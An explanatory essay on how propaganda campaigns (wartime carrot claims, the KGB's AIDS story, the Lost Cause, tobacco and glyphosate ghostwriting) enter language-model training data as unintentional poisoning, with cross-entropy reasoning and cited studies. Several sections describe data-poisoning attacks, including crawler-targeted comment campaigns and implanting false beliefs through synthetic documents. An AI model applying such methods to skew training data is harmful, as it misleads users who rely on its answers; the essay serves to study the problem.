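# Historical propaganda in AI training data as unintentional poisoning

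## What it means for propaganda to poison training data by accident

Unintentional poisoning happens when text written to influence people also changes what a language model says. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a training corpus, which is mostly web text and can run to trillions of words. Some of that text exists only because a government, a company or a political party ordered it or paid for it to persuade citizens or customers. Many of the people behind it did their work decades before anyone trained a model on web pages, but their text is in the corpora, along with whatever later writers copied from it.

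During the Second World War, for example, British government publicity told people that carrots would help them see in the dark. This is partly true. The body makes vitamin A from carrots, and a serious lack of vitamin A harms night vision, but people who already eat well gain little or no benefit from eating more carrots.

### How web text becomes an answer

Developers begin building a language model by collecting and cleaning text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this work in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, and pages in languages other than English, which cut the number of documents by 84.6%. Then it removed exact copies, near-copies (such as the same article on several sites under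 different headers) and long passages repeated across pages, which left about 9.7 billion documents. After further selection, the final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Web pages supplied 76.1% of these tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who paid for it. The team scored pages for quality with a classifier trained on examples of helpful explanations and chat answers, which a well-written press release could easily pass. Removing duplicates helps with word-for-word reprints, but much less with a journalist's rewording of the press release, which counts as a new document.

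Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token by taking in a stretch of text and assigning a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token that actually followed becomes slightly more probable. The goal is to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This formula does not measure whether the text is true. If many pages continue "carrots help you see in the" with "dark", the probability of "dark" goes up, whether the text comes from an eye clinic or a wartime leaflet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the length of pretraining at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers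 have good reason not to start over each time they find a problem in the corpus.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards those that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify, as in mathematics. This stage changes a model's manner, including what it refuses and how it hedges, and can teach it to correct a well-known myth. But most of the factual content still comes from pretraining, and human raters do not reliably catch errors. A rater who grew up with the carrot claim may well reward an answer that repeats it.

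An assistant can also look things up through retrieval, in which the system around the model searches for relevant documents, often on the web, and adds their text to the question before the model answers. This does not change the model's weights. A reader can open a retrieved page and see who published it, and the developer can quickly block a bad site. An answer from learned memory can't be traced this way, because a great many documents have each changed the weights slightly and there is no record of which ones led to a particular sentence. Retrieval can still pick up propaganda. A search for carrots and night vision may well return a page that repeats the wartime claim, but a person can then find the page that contains the error.

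### Campaigns can tell the truth

Most scholarly definitions of propaganda don't require it to be false. Auburn University's *Propaganda*, a glossary entry, allows that the information "may be true or false" and defines propaganda by the deliberate selection and slanting of the message for the propagandist's benefit. Taylor's 1990 definition, included in a University of Illinois list, also depends on whose interests the message serves. Partisan campaigns and advertising can likewise be defined by their purpose. A partisan campaign aims to win votes or support for a party, and advertising aims to sell something, so an advertisement that gives a car's correct crash-test score is still an advertisement.

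Propaganda can even consist largely of evidence. Quaranto and Stanley's *Propaganda*, a survey of the philosophical literature, opens with an 1896 book in which Frederick Hoffmann used masses of statistics to argue that Black Americans had less "vital force" than white Americans. Hoffmann slanted the argument by ruling out poor living conditions as an explanation for Black Americans' high death rates while readily accepting that explanation for European immigrants.

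Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define propaganda. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques argue that propaganda in its predominant sense is necessarily bad, and they resist applying the term to legitimate public communication. That seems right as an account of ordinary usage. For the study of training corpora, however, it is more useful to classify text by its purpose, because this identifies text whose quantity depends on someone's budget or authority as well as on the evidence. "Campaign text" is a neutral name for all such text, including later copies. The term covers even an accurate vaccination leaflet and implies no criticism of it.

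### Poisoning without a poisoner

In computer security, data poisoning is an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as one in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The taxonomy does not cover failures that involve no attacker.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examine an attack that uses software to post comments under web pages. The comments are meant for crawlers, the programs that copy the web, to collect, though human visitors may also see them. When the researchers mixed such text into the pretraining data of small models, it shifted which of two rival companies a model favoured. Post-training weakened the shift, especially in the larger models. The researchers also found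 that the content of automated advertisements on web pages does not reach the extracted text. Advertising presumably enters corpora in other ways, such as through press releases and the articles that repeat them.

In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that government control of the media already affects models' output through the text it leaves in training data. They call the mechanism conceptually similar to data poisoning, "although it does not necessarily require intent". A ministry that scripts a newspaper article to influence its citizens may also influence a model without anyone there having thought of it.

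"Unintentional poisoning" is a reasonable name for the harmful effects of campaign text in training data, provided that the term does not extend to every error in a corpus. The objection that poisoning without a poisoner is just bad data, and that a security term adds only drama, has some merit. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) separates "naturally bad" training data from data that someone has purposefully poisoned, and typing errors and honest mistakes clearly belong in the first category. But the paper's main example of large-scale poisoning is the troll farm, an operation that mass-produces false posts, and troll farms have mostly written for people. Campaign text falls between the two categories because it was written to influence people rather than a model. It therefore pushes in a consistent direction, while ordinary mistakes scatter.

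Intent still makes a practical difference. An attacker can test text against publicly available filters and rewrite it until it passes. A wartime press office could not do this, but it could use national newspapers, and later writers have had decades to repeat what it said. Its text is also normal prose, so a defence that searches for strange or hidden patterns will probably miss it. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but they worry that governments will start to exploit it deliberately.

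### Adding, removing and selecting

Campaigns distort a corpus in at least three ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence behind.

The most familiar way propaganda poisons training data by accident is repetition. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the media, writes scripts that party and commercial newspapers publish as news. A corpus that includes those newspapers repeats one author's account under many names. In principle, a researcher can detect this by looking for shared wording.

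Censorship removes text that contradicts the campaign or stops people from writing it. The Chinese government regularly blocks the Chinese-language Wikipedia, while Baidu Baike, a domestic online encyclopedia, operates under the government's censorship rules. A developer who trains on Baidu Baike therefore gets articles about democracy or protest without much of what an uncensored editor might have added. These omissions are harder to detect than repetition because there is no suspicious document to find, and filtering the data cannot restore pages that nobody was free to publish. When a campaign uses both methods, repetition adds pages that support a claim and censorship reduces the number that contradict it, so the balance in the corpus shifts further than either method would move it alone.

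A campaign can also mislead by selecting true facts. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of industry propaganda, describes how American tobacco companies did this in the 1950s. Part of their strategy was to find independent research that happened to favour the industry and publicise it. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable results and cast doubt on the rest. A fact-checker reviewing the favourable studies one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them. The distortion came from giving those studies more prominence than the others, which a training-data filter cannot detect if it judges each document separately.

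### What "model belief" means

Any effect of propaganda in the training data shows up in a model's answers, but a single answer is weak evidence because small changes in a question's wording can change it. Researchers therefore speak of a model's "beliefs", meaning the answers it gives consistently across differently worded questions. The term does not imply consciousness.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measured paraphrase consistency, the fraction of pairs of reworded inputs for which a model produces the same output. It also tested logical consistency, on which the models did worse. On one dataset, models of about 100 million parameters, small by today's standards, correctly judged 85.63% of the statements that followed from another statement. But they respected the contrapositive, which requires a model that accepts "if A, then B" and rejects B to reject A as well, only 16.51%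 of the time. A model can repeat a claim consistently without connecting it to many other claims, which is why the paper treats belief as a matter of degree.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran more demanding tests. They trained a model on invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Then they checked whether the claim turned up in related work, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. They also challenged the claim, both by telling the model that its training had included something false and by having a second model argue against it over four turns. Finally, they used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represented the false claim the way it represented true ones.

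Plausible falsehoods often passed all of these tests, while blatant ones, such as a false law of gravity, were brittle. Propagandists generally want to be plausible, and the carrot claim certainly is, so this result is not reassuring. But half of the documents in that training set supported a single invented fact, a far larger share than any real campaign has of a web corpus. The experiment shows that text alone can implant a durable belief, but not how much campaign text that would take.

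In the same tests, Slocum and colleagues also put the false fact in the model's instructions without changing its weights. The model used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that narrows the gap between prompted and learned facts. For most kinds of fact, models trained this way reasoned from a claim in the prompt nearly as often as models that had learned it from documents, though the learned claims still held up better under hostile questioning. Retrieved pages also reach a model as part of its input, so a model will probably give up a campaign claim more easily if it came from a web search than if it came from pretraining, although neither experiment used real search results.

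To test the carrot claim fairly, someone would ask the model the question in several wordings and also request something the claim affects only indirectly, such as a packing list for a night hike. They would then dispute whatever the model said.

### Common because true, or common because promoted

Even if a model passes every one of those tests and plainly holds the belief, the tests don't show why the claim was common enough for the model to learn. A claim may be common because it is true and many people had their own reasons to write it down, or because someone promoted it. Often both explanations hold. Health authorities promote vaccination schedules, for example, and a model should repeat an official schedule accurately. In a small side study of such schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that this kind of institutional text influences models too. The carrot claim is a more awkward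 case because its promoters exaggerated a real fact about vitamin A.

Counting pages cannot separate these cases. Web addresses are of limited help, since most of the state-linked text that Waight and colleagues traced in one public corpus sat outside known government and news sites. Deleting all campaign text would remove the vaccination schedules along with the tobacco pamphlets, and relying on frequency would favour whoever had paid for the most pages. To do better, a developer would need to know whether the people who repeated a claim had checked it or had only read it somewhere, which the pages rarely record.

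## How campaigns leave more text than their evidence warrants

For a few campaigns, historians can often name the people who started a claim and some of those who passed it on, because governments opened their archives after wars and revolutions and lawsuits forced companies to hand over internal emails. The claims in five such campaigns range from an outright invention to one that may yet turn out to be right. In each campaign, people with money or authority got a claim printed far more often than new evidence would have. Only tests can show whether today's models treat any of these claims as true.

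### Carrots in the blackout

The British government promoted carrots during the Second World War because it wanted people to eat what the country could grow. Sugar, bacon and butter were scarce, but by 1942 the country had a surplus of 100,000 tons of carrots, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Carrots Can't Help You See in the Dark*. Government posters advertised carrots as helping people see during the blackout, when cities put out their lights to hide from bombers. Newspaper advertisements showed a cartoon Doctor Carrot with vitamin A in his briefcase. Lord Woolton, the food minister, promoted carrots so hard that a New York Times correspondent made fun of him.

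The biology behind the officials' claim was real. *A novel device for assessing dark adaptation in field settings* recounts that in 1925 a researcher named Holm observed that rats short of vitamin A were slow to regenerate visual purple, a pigment the eye needs in dim light. *The Liver–Eye Axis of Dietary Vitamin A Homeostasis* gives night blindness as the earliest visual symptom of a deficiency. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* describes a 2005 trial in which pregnant women with night blindness ate about 4.5 ounces of cooked carrots six days a week, and after six weeks their response to darkness was close to normal. But a body that already has enough of the orange pigment in carrots often stops turning it into vitamin A. The campaign left out the condition "if you are deficient", and people have mostly repeated the claim without it.

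According to a popular account, the campaign had a secret purpose. In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) began using radar sets small enough to fit in a night fighter, and John Cunningham became the first British pilot to shoot down an enemy plane with the help of one. According to John Stolarczyk, curator of the online World Carrot Museum, the Ministry of Information credited carrots for such successes to hide the radar.

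Part of this has good support. In another article, Smithsonian magazine quotes Cunningham saying after the war that the Air Ministry had nicknamed him "Cat's Eyes" to cover up the radar. That is first-hand evidence of a cover story about eyesight, but not of one about carrots. Officials also connected carrots with the RAF. *Persuading the People*, the London Review of Books' review of David Welch's archive-based history of wartime propaganda, mentions the connection as part of a food campaign aimed at parents.

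It is unproven that anyone designed the carrot story to deceive Germany. Bryan Legate, an assistant curator at the RAF Museum, told Scientific American that the Air Ministry was happy to go along with the story but never set out to fool the Germans. The Germans knew about Britain's ground radar and had airborne radar of their own. Information from the de Havilland Aircraft Museum supports Stolarczyk's version, but Stolarczyk has no evidence that the Germans fell for the story. It seems safe to say that the government promoted carrots to feed people and used a story about good eyesight to hide radar.

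Many web pages nevertheless present the deception as fact, and several of them rely on the same curator, Stolarczyk. Gizmodo, for instance, corrects the carrot myth but then retells the radar story based on the Smithsonian article. *using carrots as a ruse* (2026), a post on the history blog Station HYPO, reproduces an older version of that article, in which Stolarczyk is "not confident" about where the carrot theory began. The current Smithsonian page omits this doubt and adds that he studied files from three archives, so he may have become more confident. Either way, the number of sites that repeat the story doesn't show how many historians have checked it.

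### AIDS and Fort Detrick

The Soviet story that the United States created AIDS is much better documented. On 7 September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent its Bulgarian counterpart a telegram about a campaign, already under way, to persuade people abroad that AIDS had come from secret American experiments with biological weapons. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in a Bulgarian archive, and he and Douglas Selvage published a translation with the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*.

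The KGB supported its case with "facts" from the Indian press. These came from an anonymous letter that the newspaper *Patriot*, a known outlet for KGB disinformation, had printed on its front page in July 1983. The letter-writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, blamed the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) describes how the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the accusation in October 1985 and cited *Patriot*. A careful reader who followed that citation would have found a newspaper from another country, but the KGB was behind both reports.

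The next year, Jakob Segal, a retired East German biologist, and his wife Lilli supported the story with a scientific paper arguing that American military scientists had built HIV from two other viruses. Copies circulated in August and September 1986 at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, claimed to have helped photocopy them. It is unclear how far the Stasi influenced the research itself. Segal always said the idea was his own, and about 90% of the records of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch are gone.

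After Harare, the sponsors no longer had to spread the story alone. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage explains that the Segals' thesis spread through the press in Africa, India and elsewhere, and that the KGB was pleased to see foreign journalists picking it up without prompting. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the CBS Evening News. Many African readers had their own reason to welcome it, because they saw the rival theory that HIV began in Africa as an attempt to blame them. The evidence for that theory was thin in the mid-1980s, but it later proved correct. The virus passed to humans from other primates in Africa.

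By 1983 some gay Americans already suspected their government of creating the AIDS virus. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, made such suspicions easier to believe. The KGB added a claim about where the virus was made. American conspiracy theorists then cited KGB-linked texts, and the KGB cited those theorists, so each side could point to the other as confirmation.

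That added detail makes the story's route to the web unusually easy to document. Selvage and Nehring treat "Fort Detrick" as a tracer, since a web page that blames the laboratory for AIDS probably draws on KGB disinformation, at least indirectly. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the campaign in 1992, yet the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Segal's thesis as late as February 2018. Selvage says that Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe AIDS conspiracy theories from the internet, including the Fort Detrick one. By one estimate, the resulting delay in introducing effective treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths.

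### The Lost Cause in schools and on monuments

After 1865, former Confederates and their descendants, rather than an intelligence service, campaigned to change how Americans remember their Civil War. They promoted what historians call the Lost Cause, an account in which slavery was not the central issue of the war and enslaved people were largely content. In *A War of Ideas*, Rivka Maizlish of the Southern Poverty Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes this movement, lists its methods as social clubs, school curricula, films, novels and more than 2,000 memorials. By the end of the First World War, one leading group, the United Daughters of the Confederacy, said it had over 100,000 members.

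Lost Cause promoters were particularly concerned with textbooks. Around 1920 Mildred Rutherford, a former historian-general of the Daughters, published a guide for judging schoolbooks which advised schools and libraries to reject any book that said the South had fought to keep its slaves. But when Mississippi left the Union in 1861, its convention had declared the state's position "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". Historians today overwhelmingly agree that slavery was the central cause of the war. The promoters were therefore contradicting documents that their own side had published, whereas the Fort Detrick story partly filled a gap in the evidence.

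Louisiana also used public money to spread this account. In 1951 the state put up a marker in Colfax, where a white mob had murdered 150 Black citizens during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. The marker called the massacre a "riot" and used the hostile phrase "carpetbag misrule" for the governments that had tried to establish civil rights. The town replaced the marker in 2023.

The later path of the Lost Cause is harder to trace than that of the AIDS story. Maizlish considers a 2023 Florida history curriculum part of the same tradition because it has teachers say that some enslaved people developed skills they could use for their "personal benefit". The resemblance is clear, but it doesn't show descent the way a chain of citations would, and there is no distinctive detail like "Fort Detrick" to separate a sentence that descends from a Confederate textbook from one that someone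 wrote independently. The account is clearly widespread online, but any estimate of how much of it descends from the original campaign is an inference.

### Tobacco and the use of true findings

The tobacco industry often did not need to make false statements. By 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked heavily than comparable patients without it. In a 1954 pamphlet, the industry countered such findings with a selection of favourable studies.

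A made-up example shows how far selection alone can shift the balance of coverage. Suppose that a product causes a disease and that 100 research teams study it, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. About 80 teams will detect it, and about 20 will miss it by chance. If each study gets one news article, readers see 80 articles that report a danger and 20 that do not. If the manufacturer then pays for nine more articles about each of the 20 studies that missed the effect, the balance becomes 80 to 200, even though every article is accurate. Someone who knew how the manufacturer had chosen the studies would ignore the extra 180 articles, since they contain no new research.

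The industry also paid for research papers. In 1991 its trade association, the Tobacco Institute, paid Gio Gori $30,077 to write a paper on tobacco smoke, which appeared in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*. Gori edited the journal from 2002 to 2009. A 2017 analysis examined the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015. It found that 96% had authors with ties to the industry and that none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and now refuses work supported by tobacco companies.

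Papers like these are known to have reached the web when journals put their back issues online. How the pamphlets of the 1950s and the newspaper stories they prompted got there is mostly inferred. Some of that text presumably came through digitised newspapers, and some through later writers who repeated the argument that the science was unsettled.

### A review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000 the same journal published the review of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded in it that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed "keeping the cost down" on a new paper by having staff write it while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled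 the 2000 review this way.

The journal took eight more years to retract the review. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, did so mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the text without being named as authors. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replies that the acknowledgements thanked the company's scientists by name. They did, but thanking people for support is different from saying that they wrote the paper.

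Sixty-six researchers have called for the journal to reinstate the review. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues point out that van den Berg identified no fraud and no flaw in the science. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors and that later reviewers who did see them reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not change its assessment, because its experts had relied on the original studies and the raw data.

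The regulators' answer is strong, since people who go back to the data are not just repeating the review. Some of the other support looks less secure. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that one of the later reviews Borgert and colleagues cite, by Helmut Greim and colleagues, is now under investigation itself. Authors on both papers under investigation stand by their work, and Greim's review openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Greim also signed the call for reinstatement. Van den Berg has said the journal will not reverse its decision.

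Researchers still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer, as PBS News reported in December in *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long considered it unlikely to cause cancer. In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health published reviews that linked glyphosate-based weedkillers to blood cancers in people and glyphosate to tumours in laboratory animals, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026). The blogger Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the reviews contained no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link. Monsanto's claim may turn out to be right, but the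 paper still did harm because readers took a company's case for its own product as the judgment of three outsiders.

In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, whose complaint led to the retraction, traced how the review was later used. They summarise their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review is among the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations, from the Web of Science database, and Borgert and colleagues put the number above 1,200. Most of the papers that cite it do not mention its origins. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand kept citing it without a warning after 2017. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about cancer and told readers that such reviews, by highly qualified toxicologists, were the most credible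 sources available.

Borgert and colleagues object that neither Kaurov nor Oreskes is a toxicologist and that a fund with links to anti-industry lawsuits paid for the pair's study. Kaurov said much the same about their expertise in AgFunderNews's *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, and explained that they were studying ghostwriting, not glyphosate. The objection about expertise is weak because counting citations doesn't require training in toxicology. A better objection is that nobody knows how many citations an honestly signed review would have collected, so the excess from Monsanto's ghostwriting, though real, hasn't been measured.

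### How the text outlives the campaign

Syndication is the simplest way for one text to become many. A news agency or publisher supplies an article and other outlets print it, which is how Novosti, the official Soviet press agency, could help spread the AIDS story abroad. Honest journalism also uses syndication. The PBS News article on glyphosate, for example, came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. When a publisher revises the original, the copies stay the same. Station HYPO's repost preserves a more careful version of the radar story, but a repost can just as easily preserve an error that the first publisher has since fixed.

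Textbooks and citations help a claim keep spreading by changing who appears to be making it. A pupil reads the Lost Cause as the school's view, and a forestry official cites the glyphosate review as toxicologists' consensus. By the third or fourth repetition, the sponsor's name is usually gone, and the writer may sincerely believe the claim.

Encyclopedias then cite these papers. Kaurov and Oreskes found that three English Wikipedia articles cited the glyphosate review on 1 December 2024. Several editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others had generally undone these changes. Under Wikipedia's rule on medical sources, they wanted peer-reviewed criticism of the paper's science before dropping it. In their review of the study, *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (2025), e_mln_e and Tilman Bayer defend the rule because it also keeps unfounded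 scares about medicines out of the encyclopedia. This is a fair defence, but the rule relies on journals to correct bad papers, and here the journal took 25 years to act. Wikipedia may also be slow to drop a paper after its retraction, since a study that Retraction Watch listed in June 2026 found that some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years.

Kaurov and Oreskes add that Wikipedia is part of many models' training data. Its direct share can be tiny, as it was for Olmo 3, so it probably influences models more through the people who copy it. One commenter on Wikipedia described a man at a meeting in southern France quoting the glyphosate article to farmers as proof that the chemical was safe. The anecdote is unverified, but encyclopedia entries get into other people's leaflets and forum posts in this way.

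Copyright law may also favour old campaigns. In the United States, works published before 1931 are now free for anyone to scan and post. These include Rutherford's guide and the 1881 history of the Confederacy by its president, Jefferson Davis, while most of the scholarship that refuted them is still in copyright. This probably gives Lost Cause writing a larger share of the free web, but that is only an inference, and the same law also frees the writings of abolitionists and the secession declarations themselves.

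Price has a similar effect. Someone curious about AIDS could watch a 1989 West German documentary featuring the Segals for free on YouTube (the Stasi claimed to have secretly helped pay for it, which the filmmakers deny), while Selvage's detailed articles appeared in a subscription academic journal. A crawler faces the same barrier as a reader without a subscription, so corpora probably contain more free material than paid material. Historians can help correct this imbalance by publishing free versions, as Selvage and Nehring did with their translated telegrams.

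Debunking pages also add to the text a campaign leaves, even though their writers are trying to stop the claim. To correct a myth, the writers have to state it, often in the headline, and they can spread new errors. Most online accounts of the AIDS campaign call it Operation "Infektion". Selvage and Nehring found that name nowhere in the Bulgarian or East German files on AIDS, where the Stasi's codename was "Denver". "Infektion" came from a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved, and debunkers who were right about the KGB copied his mistake. When Selvage and Nehring searched Google in October 2019 for the wrong name together with "AIDS" and "KGB", they got 86,700 results, and the New York Times had used the name as the title of a video series about disinformation. Debunking pages also contain the words "AIDS" and "Fort Detrick", so anyone who uses that pair to count Soviet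 propaganda in a corpus will also count pages that expose it.

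## How often a claim appears and how well a model recalls it

A propaganda campaign's extra text affects a language model because pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the corpus. If most passages on a question give the same answer, the model learns to give that answer a high probability, whether those passages come from independent witnesses or from one press office.

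### The best prediction copies the proportions

Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus ask, in the same words, whether extra carrots improve the night vision of people who already eat well. In 900 of them the next word is "yes", and in 100 it is "no". The model gives some probability *q* to "yes" and 1 − *q* to "no". The average of −log *p* that pretraining minimises, known as the cross-entropy loss, is then:

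*L*(*q*) = −0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*)

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.325 at *q* = 0.9 but rises to 0.470 at *q* = 0.99, because the model then gives a probability of only 0.01 to a word that appears in 100 passages. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, and solving −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*) = 0 gives *q* = 0.9.

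The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If continuation *x* follows a context with frequency *p*(*x*) and the model gives it probability *q*(*x*), the loss is

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The first sum depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every *x*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, which is called frequency matching.

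The better answer in the carrot example is "no". But a model that gave "no" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 2.083, more than six times the minimum, and further training would make it more likely to repeat the popular mistake.

The answer users see depends on how the program picks words. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the program draws words at random according to the model's probabilities, "yes" will come up nine times in ten. If the program always takes the most probable word, every user will get "yes", and the same would happen if the probability were 51%. With this second method, a campaign that slightly shifts a nearly even split can therefore change the answer for every user.

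Real networks come fairly close to this ideal in simple tests. *Anchor function* (2024) describes a small network trained on number sequences, 80% of which followed one rule and 20% a contradictory one. Its top answer matched the training data 80% of the time, the highest rate any fixed choice could achieve. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four existing language models further on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people, the text contained two versions that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person went to university. Each model favored the second version for between 486 and 503 of these people, about what chance would produce.

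Frequency is only one influence. If a corpus gives each maths problem one right and one wrong solution, frequency matching predicts a score of 0.500, but *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one.

### The same claim in different kinds of document

A model predicts each word from the text before it, so its predictions depend on how often words appear in similar contexts. Suppose that 870 of the carrot passages are on food and lifestyle pages, where 850 contain "yes" and 20 contain "no". The other 130 are on medical pages, where 50 contain "yes" and 80 contain "no". The totals are still 900 and 100, but a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart minimises its average loss by giving "yes" a probability of 98% on lifestyle pages and 38% on medical ones. This lowers the loss from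 0.325 to 0.182, so training pushes the model to learn the difference. The same model may then repeat the myth to someone who asks in the style of a recipe blog and correct it for someone who writes like a doctor.

Where a campaign places its text also matters. Fifty more "yes" passages on the lifestyle pages would hardly change anything, but on the medical pages they would raise the share of "yes" from 38% to 56%. A ghostwritten journal article, such as the glyphosate review, could therefore influence a model more than its length suggests, because it adds to the kind of text that usually contains the corrections.

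Some evidence suggests that real text gives a model such cues. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as real or not. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false". Two events from the same article were both labelled false in 0.09% of cases, compared with the 0.044% expected if the labels were scattered at random. The paper concludes that a model can lower its loss by tracking whether a page has already contained something false. This is only modest support, since such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

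A model may also learn to judge claims by how true they sound. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by showing models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, they switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. A model that relies on what sounds true would have difficulty judging plausible claims from a propaganda campaign.

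### More documents, better recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in several training corpora that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could read the relevant background did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

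To test whether the relationship was causal, the researchers removed every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of one corpus, and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell most on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. The document counts were rough, since in a check of 300 questions, only a third of the sampled documents contained enough information to give the answer. The strong relationship is more impressive given such rough counts.

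Kandpal and colleagues also compared five corpora and found that facts ranked in a similar order of frequency in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer who switches to another web corpus will probably get much the same facts in similar proportions, presumably including the campaign claims. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between frequency and recall appeared in several languages and emerged early in pretraining.

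Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout in rural areas. A verification service that Smith co-founded checked 8,913 references against academic catalogues, and its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' on 94.4% of ratings. Another model judged whether each reference was relevant. The researchers multiplied the scores for authenticity and relevance to get the quality of recall, from 0 to 1, and fitted this curve:

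quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. *S* stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) is a sigmoid, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The fit used 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and gave α = 1.48 and β = 0.46.

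With these values, ten times as much text on a topic raises quality from 0.50 to 0.61, while a model ten times the size would reach 0.81. Near the top of the curve, the same increase in text raises quality only from 0.90 to 0.93. If the same curve applied to campaign claims, extra repetition would matter most for claims that a model could almost recall and would add little to those it already recalled well.

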